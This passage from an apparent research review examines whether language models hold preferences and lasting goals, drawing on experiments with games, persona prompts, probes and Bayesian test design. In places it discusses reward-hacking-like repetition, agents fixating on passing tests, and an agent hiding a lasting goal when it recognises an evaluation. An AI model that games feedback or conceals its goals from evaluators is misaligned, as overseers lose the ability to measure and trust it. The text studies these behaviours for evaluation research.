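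Researchers can make a model's sacrifice more real by having it give up progress on a task. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether five models would help other AI agents in seven simulated settings. Claude Opus 4.8 generally showed the most consideration for other agents, and it showed more when it had to give up less to help. One would expect this if it cared about both the other agent and its own work. But Cassel and colleagues warn that they can't easily tell whether concern for the other agent caused the help.

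### What models do when nobody sets a task

Wang and colleagues also told each model to write about anything it wanted, in any format and style, and collected 20 essays from each. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled the tone of 336 of the 400 essays (84%) "contemplative". The most common subjects were memory and attention, and the models seldom wrote anything informative or instructive, even though people mostly use them for that.

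The figure may depend partly on Llama's vocabulary, since Llama chose its own labels and was also one of the 20 authors. The prompt may also have influenced the result, because it asked for a piece of writing without a practical purpose, and a reflective essay is a very conventional response to that. Still, the preference is not limited to a single prompt, since models in the Quora experiment usually picked questions based on this kind of writing over questions from real people.

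However, what a model chooses seems to depend on the tools it has. In separate sessions, Wang and colleagues told each model that it had some free time and gave it a terminal and web access for up to ten turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Some weaker models got confused by the tools and stopped early. The models that had written such similar essays did quite different things in these sessions, so the essays alone would have given a misleading idea of how they spend their free time.

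In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) studied free choice in a more controlled setting. After a short practice, a player makes 144 attempts at brewing potions, each time choosing one of six potions and trying to discover its recipe. Some potions need two ingredients and others need four. The player then takes a surprise test on all the recipes. Molinaro and colleagues ran five models 50 times each and compared them with 175 people, who received nothing extra for learning the recipes.

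People typically explored, learned several recipes and then rehearsed them in turn. They succeeded in brewing their chosen potion in 40% of attempts. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often, but GPT-5 and Qwen did much worse in a surprise test because they had kept brewing potions they already knew. GPT-5, Qwen and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also chose the easier potions more often than people did. Gemini behaved most like people, although its runs were less varied.

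Molinaro and colleagues compare this repetition to reward hacking, because the models exploited known recipes to get positive feedback even though nobody had offered them a reward. If so, the models treated the game's feedback as a score to maximise, much as the agents in the ExploitGym test fixated on passing. But the prompt also included the model's earlier choices, and the model may simply have continued the pattern. Claude repeated its choices more than people did but brewed fewer potions correctly, so exploiting known recipes can't fully explain the repetition.

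Position bias appeared here too. Gemini, Claude and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, chose the first potion on the list more often than people did, while Qwen favoured later ones and GPT-5 showed no bias. When Molinaro and colleagues had Qwen reason step by step, its position bias largely disappeared, but it still preferred easy potions and kept repeating them.

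## Do the preferences measured in one task guide behaviour in others?

A model's choice of "save 60 giant pandas" over "save one cockroach" shows only how it answers that question. If the model wants pandas to survive, that should also affect other things it does, such as how well it writes an essay when a good essay would save them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5.

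In their post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Zhou and Ackerman first measured each model's preferences with forced choices between described outcomes, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The outcomes were policies, or numbers of lives saved among people of various religions, people of various countries, and animals of various species. They fitted a utility ranking for each model and each kind of outcome. On average, the rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and the worst predicted 88.9%. The rankings were sensible in some ways, almost always placing more lives above fewer lives of the same kind. But they also showed biases that developers presumably never intended, such as valuing people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims much more than Christians.

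Each model then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt said that the work was a competition entry and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. The promised outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the pieces written under the two versions without seeing the promises. They read each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

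Leaving out ties, the judges preferred the piece written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Zhou and Ackerman used the same procedure to compare several other pairs of prompts:

| First prompt | Second prompt | Judges preferred the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
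| High-ranked outcome | Healthcare at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

### What the controls rule out

The result for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes would be hard to interpret without the other comparisons, because the models might already have been doing their best, the judges might have been unable to tell good work from mediocre work, or the models might have ignored any information about a sponsor.

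The appeal for effort addresses the first two possibilities. Both prompts in that comparison included a promise to fund healthcare at a children's hospital. One also included the appeal, a statement that the work was extremely important and a request for the most care the model could take. The appeal reliably improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect it. Promising high-ranked outcomes produced no better work than the hospital promise without the appeal.

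This check matters because many tasks would have failed it. Zhou and Ackerman began with standard benchmarks in science, maths and coding, and found that even a very strong appeal for effort didn't raise the scores. They later tried their promises on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The models solved 57.7% of the problems when promised high-ranked outcomes, 59.5% when promised low-ranked ones and 57.3% with no promise. If appeals for effort can't change the scores on LiveCodeBench either, this result adds little evidence that the outcomes don't motivate the models.

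The judges tended to favour longer pieces, and the appeal made incident reports about 66 words longer. But length doesn't seem to explain everything, because a fourth model also rated the essays' arguments as deeper after an adjustment for length. High-ranked outcomes had no statistically significant effect on any of these features after correction for the number of comparisons. Grant abstracts were about 5 words longer with high-ranked outcomes, compared with 14 with the appeal.

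A small effect is still possible, because the judges tied on 4,535 of the 8,400 pairs and the confidence interval reaches 53.6%. But even an effect of that size would be much smaller than the effect of asking the model to try harder.

### Does the model believe the promise?

A reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake, and that an agent that badly wanted to save pandas would have no reason to work harder for a sponsor that didn't exist. Zhou and Ackerman reply that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing. They had also repeated the essay task with reasoning switched on and found the same null result. Two other models reviewed that reasoning and judged that it seldom showed suspicion and much more often took the scenario at face value.

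The evidence from the models' reasoning is the more convincing reply. The harmful outcomes included funding bioweapons that target particular ethnic groups. Post-training teaches models to avoid such outcomes, and a model could do so without believing that any sponsor existed. Some models refused to write at all. Zhou and Ackerman removed these refusals before the judging, but the remaining poor work might have been a milder form of refusal.

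Even a model that believed the promise might not have tried harder, because it would get the outcome only by beating unknown competitors and might have expected extra effort to make little difference. The prompt for essays also instructed it to focus solely on the topic. A model that followed this instruction would have stopped thinking about the pandas while it wrote, much as Nguyen's striving player stops thinking about why she is playing.

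It would help to know how people behave in the same tasks. Volunteers who would much rather save 60 pandas than one cockroach might write equally good essays for either, especially if they always try to write well. Zhou and Ackerman agree that a human comparison would be useful, but it was beyond the project's scope and budget.

Bad outcomes also seem to affect the models more than good ones. In the 10% of pairs with the largest utility gap, the higher-ranked side won 57.3% of the time. The post traces this to very low-ranked policies, for which the models apparently wrote worse, while high-ranked policies did no better than an unspecified outcome. The harmful outcomes that Zhou and Ackerman chose would presumably have ranked very low too, although they didn't measure this. Models may therefore make less effort for outcomes they strongly reject, but no extra effort for those they favour.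 Training against harmful requests could explain much of this.

The experiment is good evidence that ordinary differences in how these seven models rank outcomes don't lead them to write better. The evidence about the worst outcomes is less clear. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models because of the cost.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

A preference could also affect what a model recommends or refuses to do. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested this with five frontier models, labelled A to E. They measured how each model ranked 72 possible donation recipients, using two methods that gave very similar results. They never instructed the models to act on these rankings.

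All five models followed their rankings closely when simulated users asked for advice about donations. They also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low. A user who gets a refusal would have no way of knowing that the model might have answered the same question about another entity.

However, "Which of these do you prefer?" and "Which of these should I give to?" are very similar questions. A model could answer both from the same associations, even if it has no preference about what happens to the money.

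Slama and colleagues then gave the models 9,427 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ benchmark and framed the work as bringing donations to one of the entities. Models B and C were slightly more accurate when working for entities they preferred, D was less accurate, and A and E showed no significant relationship between preference and accuracy. The effects were small. Model C answered 88.9% correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 questions. Slama and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect in two models would count as weak evidence.

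Refusals on a sample of 500 of these questions were just as mixed. Models A and B never refused. Model C refused more often for entities it ranked low (a rank correlation of 0.69), D refused more often for entities it ranked high (−0.54), and E showed no significant pattern.

Model D therefore did worse in both respects for the entities it claimed to prefer. A preference for them to have money is unlikely to explain this. Something else about the entities, such as how controversial they are, might have affected both the ranking and the work. Slama and colleagues stress that they found correlations and haven't shown that the preferences caused anything.

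The models' explanations for refusing weren't always informative. When the money would go to an entity it ranked low, Model C was more likely to object that answering would be cheating. But every entity was paired with the same 500 questions, so the questions can't explain the difference.

Slama and colleagues also tried agentic tasks, using 53 from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 16 hacking puzzles from Cybench. They compared each model's five most preferred entities with its five least preferred and found no significant differences. But with 1,325 attempts per group on GAIA and 400 on Cybench, they could easily have missed an effect as small as Model C's on BoolQ. They also found no evidence that preferences had a different effect on agentic tasks than on BoolQ. The results therefore don't show that preferences stop mattering when the work gets harder.

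Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training for helpfulness might lead a model to do well whoever benefits, in which case its preferences could show up where that training is weaker or the task is ambiguous. Or the rankings might be associations learned from text, which could be very consistent without influencing behaviour much. They think the second explanation is more likely. They deliberately kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so they didn't test whether a model would make plans to help an entity it favoured.

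### Professed values and chosen actions

Models' more general statements about values can also fail to match their choices. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared models' stated values with the actions they chose when those values were relevant, using a dataset of about 14,800 actions covering 12 cultures and 11 social topics. The mismatches were substantial and varied a lot between scenarios and models. Zhou and Ackerman cite a similar finding by Xu and colleagues that models often endorse a position and then act inconsistently with it. Yamin and colleagues found a similar gap in medical decisions.

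Some of these mismatches are less serious than they sound. A person can sincerely say they value both honesty and kindness, but that statement doesn't determine what they should tell a friend about a bad haircut. Shen and colleagues also had models choose among descriptions of actions, so the gap appeared before the models had to carry out any action.

### Separating preferences from poor planning

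Choices in a game with another player are especially hard to interpret, because they depend on how far ahead the player looks and what it expects the other to do. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate a model's preferences and its way of making decisions at the same time. Apart from a constant scaling factor, they write its utility as

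$$U = \theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\right] - \theta_{eq}|X-Y| + \theta_{env}E$$

Here $X$ is the model's own money, $Y$ is its partner's, and $E$ is the effect on the environment. The weight on money is $\theta_m$, and $\theta_a$ is altruism, the share of that weight that goes to the partner's money. The weights on inequality and the environment are $\theta_{eq}$ and $\theta_{env}$. A negative $\theta_{eq}$ means the model's choices favour inequality. The absolute values of $\theta_m$, $\theta_{eq}$ and $\theta_{env}$ add up to 1.

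A second formula turns utility into the probability of each action $a$:

$$P(a) = (1-\epsilon)\left[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a) + \omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a)\right] + \frac{\epsilon}{n}$$

In a fraction $\epsilon$ of choices, the model picks at random from the $n$ available actions. Otherwise, it considers only the current round ($p_{\text{one}}$) with probability $\omega$, or plans to the end of the game ($p_{\text{full}}$) with probability $1-\omega$. Both kinds of planning use the Boltzmann rule, with a bonus or penalty for repeating the previous action. The full planner can also discount later rounds.

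A small example shows why the planning terms matter. Suppose a model and a partner can contribute to a common fund over two rounds, and each token contributed returns 0.6 to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the other player. In round two, the partner contributes whatever the model contributed in round one. A completely selfish model that plans ahead will contribute in round one, because it loses 0.4 per token now and gains 0.8 later. If it considers only the current round, or counts later gains at less than half their value, it will contribute nothing. In round two the model has nothing more to gain from the partner, so if it cares only about how much money each player gets, it will contribute only if its altruism is above one third. A researcher who assumed that the model never planned ahead would mistake a selfish model's round-one contribution for generosity.

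Abels and colleagues require the model to favour actions with higher utility or choose at random, which excludes Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational agent. They also acknowledge that estimating preferences and decision-making together may not separate them uniquely.

### From preference tests to games

Abels and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play three games for one to five rounds against a scripted partner. The prompt told the models the partner's rule. The first game was a public goods game like the example. In the second, the collective-risk dilemma, the players might lose some of the money they kept unless they contributed enough between them. In the third, the common-pool resource dilemma, they drew on a shared stock that could collapse. The models also took 15 preference tests, ten established and five new. These tests included dividing money with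 a passive recipient and spending tokens to retire EU emission permits.

The models looked much less generous in the games than in the tests. Without any instructions about what to value, all three weighted their own money and the other party's about equally in the tests, but their altruism was close to zero in every game. They gave the environment a high weight in the tests and a much lower one in the games. They gave inequality little weight in either.

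To find out whether these differences affected behaviour, Abels and colleagues used the preferences from the tests to predict moves in the final round of each game, where planning ahead makes no difference because no rounds follow. All three models still earned more for themselves than predicted in all three games, so a failure to plan can't be the whole explanation.

The models may have treated the options in the two settings as different things. An emission permit is obviously connected to climate change, while the games measured the environment in abstract units, so a model could reasonably value the permit more than the units. A partner in a game may also seem more like an opponent than a passive recipient does. Cook and colleagues found that models moved towards keeping more money when a prompt hid the social setting. If this explanation is right, the models' preferences might be fairly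 stable once the options are distinguished more finely, but the tests would still be a poor guide to how the models play.

### From one game to another

Behaviour in one game was a better guide to behaviour in another. Abels and colleagues tested this by giving the models 24 personas with different priorities, such as caring only about the environment or caring equally about both players' money. One persona cared about none of the outcomes, so only the other 23 had target weights to compare with the estimates.

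The estimates broadly followed the instructions, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the tests. In the games, the average estimate was 0.05 for personas with no altruism and 0.93 for those with complete altruism. Intermediate priorities were much harder to tell apart. Intended weights on money of one third and one half produced estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. The persona that cared only about the environment behaved very differently from game to game, with an estimated environmental weight of 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.423 in the common-pool resource dilemma.

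Abels and colleagues then took all the estimates from one game, including those for planning, noise and repetition, and used them unchanged to predict moves in another. For comparison, they also predicted moves by assuming that the agent had its persona's intended priorities and played almost perfectly. The estimates from the other game usually predicted the chosen move at least as well as this assumption did, with modest exceptions such as Qwen's play in the common-pool resource dilemma. Estimates from the collective-risk dilemma were the best at predicting moves in the other two games.

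The comparison favours the transferred estimates on some measures, because a predictor that assumes nearly perfect play scores very badly whenever the model makes a mistake. The results were mixed when Abels and colleagues instead compared the overall outcomes of the predicted and actual moves. Estimates from the common-pool resource dilemma always predicted outcomes in the public goods game less accurately than the intended priorities did.

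A more serious difficulty is that the persona instructions were the same in every game. A model that follows an instruction to protect the environment will tend to protect it in both games, so part of the transfer is consistency in following instructions. But some departures from the instructions also recurred across games, especially in how the models weighed inequality, and instruction-following alone wouldn't predict that. The models without personas showed almost no altruism in any of the three games.

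The games were also fairly similar, since all of them had tokens, numerical rules, scripted partners and moves from 0 to 10. Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each game and each persona, so they don't know how much the estimates would change under the kind of rewording that greatly changed one model's risk aversion in Buchanan and Foster's experiment.

### Can a preference do harm if it doesn't motivate?

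So far, preferences have transferred best between similar choices, as when a ranking of entities predicts donation advice or play in one game predicts play in another. They don't transfer between all choice tasks, however, since the preference tests predicted play in the games poorly. Researchers have found little sign that a model performs better when its work would bring about an outcome it prefers, apart from slight gains on BoolQ in two of five models.

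Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences that look misaligned are "not necessarily a safety concern". This is reasonable for harms that require sustained effort, such as a covert plan to help one nationality at the expense of others. A model that won't write a better essay to save 1,000 lives seems unlikely to carry out such a plan because of how it ranks nationalities.

But a model can act on a ranking without trying any harder than usual. If it values people from some countries more than others, and a charity asks which of two clinics to fund, one biased recommendation is enough to do harm. Slama and colleagues found that recommendations of roughly this kind follow models' rankings. Much of an agent's ordinary work also involves choosing, for example, which applicants to shortlist or which complaint to answer first, and a bias could affect those choices even if the model did not want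 any particular outcome.

Relying on a good result would be equally risky. The models that Abels and colleagues tested valued other people's money as much as their own, but stopped doing so when they had a partner to play against. Someone who had seen only the tests without a partner might have trusted the models to negotiate fairly on behalf of several people.

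## Which observations could tell a goal held for the task from one held beyond it?

To find out whether an agent's goal lasts beyond a task, a researcher needs observations that would probably have turned out differently if it didn't. Bayes' theorem makes this precise. Suppose that, before the coin game, a researcher gives a probability of 0.2 to the agent having a lasting goal of getting coins, and 0.8 to its having only a task-bound one. Let $L$ be the lasting goal, $B$ the task-bound goal, and $E$ what the agent does. Then

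$$P(L\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid L)\,P(L)}{P(E\mid L)\,P(L)+P(E\mid B)\,P(B)}$$

If the agent would take coins in 90% of rounds under either goal, its moves are equally likely under both, so the probability of a lasting goal stays at its starting value of 0.2 whether we observe 100 rounds or a million.

A single choice after the game is better evidence of whether the agent's goal is lasting or task-bound than any number of rounds within it. Suppose the game ends, but the agent can keep taking coins if it lets its next assignment suffer. The researcher thinks it would do so with probability 0.7 if it had a lasting goal and 0.05 if it had a task-bound one. If the agent takes the coins, the probability of a lasting goal rises from 0.2 to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.04), or 0.78. If it declines, the probability falls to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.76), or 0.07.

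These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on the 0.05. Language models often repeat their earlier actions, like the models that kept brewing potions they already knew. After 100 rounds of taking coins, a model with no further interest in them might easily take a few more. If the chance of that were 0.4 rather than 0.05, taking coins would raise the probability of a lasting goal only from 0.2 to 0.3. A researcher could check by having another copy of the agent give coins away for 100 rounds, then ending the game the same way. If that copy kept giving coins away even though this harmed its next assignment, repetition would explain much of the behaviour.

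Friedman and Duede recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail it. Checking whether an agent takes coins after the game is close to a severe test of the lasting-goal claim if an agent without a lasting goal would take them with probability 0.05, but not if that probability is 0.4. Running the same prompt ten times doesn't make the test more severe, because a misleading phrase in the prompt could produce the same mistake every time.

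The test also fails if an agent with a lasting goal knows that it is being watched and declines the coins as often as an agent without one. Both then take the coins with probability 0.05, so the researcher's estimate of the probability of a lasting goal stays at 0.2 whether the agent takes them or not. If the agent with a lasting goal recognises the test only half the time, it takes the coins with probability 0.375. Seeing an agent take them then raises the estimate to 0.65, while seeing it decline lowers the estimate only to 0.14. If the agent recognises the test nine times out of ten, declining lowers the estimate only to 0.19. Declining is therefore weak evidence against a lasting goal when the agent may be hiding one. Taking the coins can also mislead the researcher if the agent imagines a hidden scorer, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

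### Six changes to the coin game

Changing the game is useful when the possible explanations of the agent's behaviour make different predictions about the new version. The table applies this to the explanations from the original coin game.

| Change | Who should still favour coins | Who should stop favouring them |
|---|---|---|
| End the game but leave coins within reach | An agent that wants resources or is playing a greedy trader | An agent that wanted to win, obey the instruction or please the evaluator |
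| Offer an exit, with a choice between another coin game and unrelated work | An agent that wants resources, wants to win or is playing a trader | An agent that only follows instructions |
| Attach a cost to coins taken after the game | An agent that badly wants resources | An agent with a mild interest or a habit |
| Ask for the fewest coins | An agent that wants resources | An agent that wants to win, obey or please the evaluator |
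| Replace the trader with another persona | An agent with any goal other than playing its character | An agent that was playing the trader |
| Keep the instruction but remove the score | An agent that wants resources or obeys the instruction | An agent that wanted to win or please the evaluator |

Ending the game tests whether a goal outlasts the task only if the agent believes the game is over. An agent that suspects another round is coming has a reason to keep collecting coins, even if it wants them only for the game. Stopping can be equally misleading, because most language-model agents act only when prompted. If the program shuts down after round 100, the agent has no chance to show a lasting goal. The agent has to be kept running, with coins available and something else to do.

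**An exit** makes the agent choose between activities, and Nguyen's examples suggest that players reveal most about their values in such choices. But an agent that enjoys contests would also pick the second coin game, even if it didn't care about coins. Adding a game without coins would help to separate the two motives. The researcher should also vary the order of the options, because models often choose by position. Some trials should start in a fresh conversation, so that 100 rounds of coins don't make another coin game the obvious continuation.

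Making an agent give something up to pursue a goal shows how strong the goal is, especially if the researcher varies the amount. If the agent takes the same number of coins however much it has to give up, it may be acting out of habit, or it may not care about what it is giving up. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) ran into a related problem in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They let models measure a block's height as often as they liked and counted the measurements as a sign of motivation. Weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and kept measuring, which made them look motivated.

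The model should also have to make its sacrifice for the goal after the game ends. In another of their tests, a tower of blocks fell down when it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models that kept rebuilding mostly scored well on the other measures of how fully models pursue an assigned goal, although the Gemini models were an exception. A model that persists in this way might sacrifice a lot for coins during the game simply because someone told it to get them.

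An obedient agent that likes coins might still give them away when asked to end up with the fewest, just as an employee can carry out a policy she dislikes. Obedience can therefore hide a lasting goal, though the agent's mistakes could still provide evidence of it. Suppose the agent follows the instruction in 90% of rounds when asked for the most coins, but in only 70% when asked for the fewest. If giving coins away is no harder than taking them, the difference suggests that the agent favours coins to some extent regardless of the instruction.

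A new persona brings its own preferences. If a ruthless trader takes coins and a kindly teacher doesn't, the teacher persona may have added a reason to be generous rather than removed a reason to be greedy. Testing several unrelated personas is therefore better than testing one opposite persona. A goal that disappears when the persona changes may still matter a great deal in practice, because a goal that belongs to the default persona could appear in almost everything the model does.

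**Removing the score** may not remove an agent's habits. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent always collected the key it needed. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

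Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt didn't fully suppress this association. It would be strange to conclude that the model has a lasting desire for keys. An agent that picks up coins after they stop counting might also be acting on a learned association. Adding a penalty for taking the key would help distinguish the two explanations, since an agent acting on a loose association should give up the key more readily than one that wants it.

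Telling an agent that nobody will score its work can also make it careless. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother", it built worse towers. An agent that took fewer coins after a similar message might be putting less effort into everything, so the researcher would need to check whether unrelated parts of its work got worse too.

Combining changes can narrow down the agent's possible goals further. If the researcher ends the game and replaces the trader at the same time, only the agent in the table that wants resources should still take coins. But if the agent being tested stops, the new persona may be the cause, so the researcher also has to test each change separately. Arghal and colleagues point out that the assumptions behind Amin and Singh's result about well-chosen environments are unlikely to hold for language-model agents, so that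 result doesn't provide a shortcut here.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Several researchers have tried to measure how strongly an agent's behaviour points towards a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's view of goals as predictive patterns into a number. They ask how much better one can predict an agent's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. For a single decision between $n$ options, their measure is

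$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_{\beta}(D)-\log\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. $D$ is the agent's decision, $\pi$ is its actual policy, and $\pi_\beta$ is the policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent with utility function $U$. Choosing the best $\beta$ allows for agents that pursue the goal imperfectly.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. The coin-game agent, which takes coins 90% of the time, scores about 0.37 per round, whether or not it will still want coins tomorrow. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, so Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed agent gets the same score as the original.

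MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result that explains why it is so hard to tell whether an agent wants coins or wants to win. Suppose the agent's moves can affect who wins only by changing the final coin totals. If the observer considers every possible utility function over coin totals and every one over who wins, the agent must score at least as high for coin totals as for winning. An agent that cares only about winning will therefore look at least as interested in coins. They call coins here a pseudo-terminal goal, because they are a means to an end but look like an end in itself. Asking for the fewest coins helps separate the two goals, since the agent now needs a different total to win.

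The choice of which goal to test for matters just as much. If a researcher asks for the most coins in half of the games and the fewest in the other half, an agent that complies 90% of the time scores zero when the goal being tested is coins alone. The score returns to 0.37 when the goal includes the instruction, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend for agents that take instructions.

An observer can also attribute too narrow a goal. MacDermott and colleagues used a small grid in which the agent had to reach a goal square, then enlarged the goal to as many as four squares. The best policy still headed for the nearest of them, so the agent seemed to want only the nearest squares when the observer had to infer the goal from behaviour. Likewise, an agent that wanted resources of any kind would look like one that wanted coins if coins were the easiest resource to get.

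*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses a ratio, resembling the Bayesian calculation, of how likely a policy would be under a more goal-directed way of generating policies to how likely it would be under a less goal-directed one. A high ratio is evidence that the agent is pursuing some goal. To tell whether that goal extends beyond the task, we need to compare how likely the behaviour is under a lasting goal with how likely it is under a task-bound one. In the original coin game that ratio is 1, so the behaviour doesn't favour either explanation.

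Everitt and colleagues separate goal-directedness from ability, which the other measures don't do. Their score is

$$\text{GD}=\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{performance at full ability}-\text{random performance}}$$

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. A random pair would give 15 cm, and the model can measure blocks well enough to reach 19 cm. If it builds an 18 cm tower, its goal-directedness score is 0.75, because it gained 3 of the possible 4 cm over a random pair. The study estimated full ability by testing each skill in a separate, smaller task. All eight models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger job. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks.

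The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that how fully a model uses its abilities is a fairly stable trait. But Everitt and colleagues measured effort only towards the goal in the prompt, and they say they didn't measure intrinsic goals or goals from fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). A model could score 1 on every task because it always does its best at what people ask, yet stop pursuing each goal as soon as the task ends.

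*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internal states. The results above support part of this, because an agent's score depends on which variables the observer chooses. However, a researcher can test whether the agent will give something up for coins after the game without first deciding what a goal really is. The agent's behaviour can show that the researcher's prediction was wrong, even though the researcher chose what to test.

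### Looking inside the model

An agent may make a surprising move because it wants something unexpected or because it has a mistaken belief, as with Alice's call in the poker game. Arghal and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by training a probe to predict what was in each square of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. They assembled the predictions into a map of the agent's beliefs. On average across conditions, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded map. Many of the agent's errors may therefore have come from inaccurate beliefs about where things were.

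Some of these matches are probably due to chance. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so a mistake can look sensible even on an inaccurate map. On the most maze-like grids, where there are fewer good moves, the figure was 37.4%. Arghal and colleagues also changed the model's choices only when they edited its activity in all layers at once, which makes it harder to say that the agent was using the particular state the probe had read.

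Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, estimated beliefs, values and actions separately. They studied 3,194 decisions by the same model on a grid with a key, a door and a goal. They used probes to estimate what the model believed about its position, the key and the door. To estimate its values, they used inverse reinforcement learning to find the state values that best explained the model's moves, assuming that the model tends to move to the neighbouring state with the highest value.

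The fitted values correctly predicted 45.2% of moves from new states when the model had reasoned first, and 29.2% when it had to answer at once. Guessing among the four moves would be right 25% of the time. In a separate experiment with four rooms, fitting values to the shortest-path moves instead of the model's own raised accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%. The model's internal activity evidently contained enough information to rank states correctly for the task, but its own moves didn't follow any such ranking closely. This is a good reason not to treat the fitted values as a list of the model's goals.

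Okcu and colleagues then calculated a belief-action gap, the expected value that the agent loses by choosing its actual move instead of the best move given its estimated beliefs. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, but the probes decoded the model's position less accurately after reasoning, with exact accuracy on new states falling from 34.8% to 13.1%. The model's moves had become more consistent with its estimated beliefs and values even though its estimated beliefs had become vaguer.

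A gap could mean that the model had the relevant information but failed to act on it. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still moved into it. But the average gap also depends on how accurate the estimates are, and the estimated values predicted fewer than half of the moves. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that they recovered an inferred preference structure rather than the model's true values, and that a successful probe shows only that information is available.

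Their interventions show the difference between reading a model's internal state and controlling its behaviour. They added a sentence to the model's reasoning asserting that its second-favourite move was correct. This sentence switched the model's preferred move every time when the model gave its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when the probability was 0.95 or above. By contrast, pushing the model's internal activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push. Gilg and colleagues were much more successful at controlling Gemma's choices between tasks, so the effect may depend on the model, the kind of choice and the method of editing.

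The timing of decisions also matters when inferring an agent's motives from its written reasoning. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points and made it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where they could identify a written commitment to a move, the preference almost always settled before that commitment, by a median of 523 tokens. Near the end of its reasoning, a model may therefore be defending a choice it has already made.

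Neither grid-world study tests whether a goal lasts beyond the task, because the agent had the same assigned destination throughout. To test this, researchers would have to find an internal state that seems to represent the goal as worth reaching, then end the task and see whether that state still influences the model's choices.

This fits Friedman and Duede's argument that researchers can't attribute attitudes from internal states without also studying behaviour. One of their worries is that a probe's results depend on how researchers label the data. When researchers probed a model trained on the board game Othello, they got very different results from labelling squares as black or white than from labelling them by whose turn it was. In the coin game, a probe labelled "wants coins" might instead detect what counts towards the score or what the user requested, since all three coincide. The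 researcher needs situations where the three differ, and the six changes above can create them.

Friedman and Duede also give an example from biology. Certain fish produce weak electric fields and change them when another fish's field interferes. Researchers studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that prey produced much more localised signals, and when they applied signals like these, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, a researcher who studies a model only while it plays the coin game might never activate the mechanism that matters elsewhere.

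Still, internal evidence could be most useful where behavioural tests are weakest. If an agent with a lasting goal recognises a test and declines the coins, it behaves like an agent with no such goal, but its internal activity may differ. To rely on internal evidence, researchers need to know how often their methods detect a hidden goal when one exists.

### Audits of planted goals

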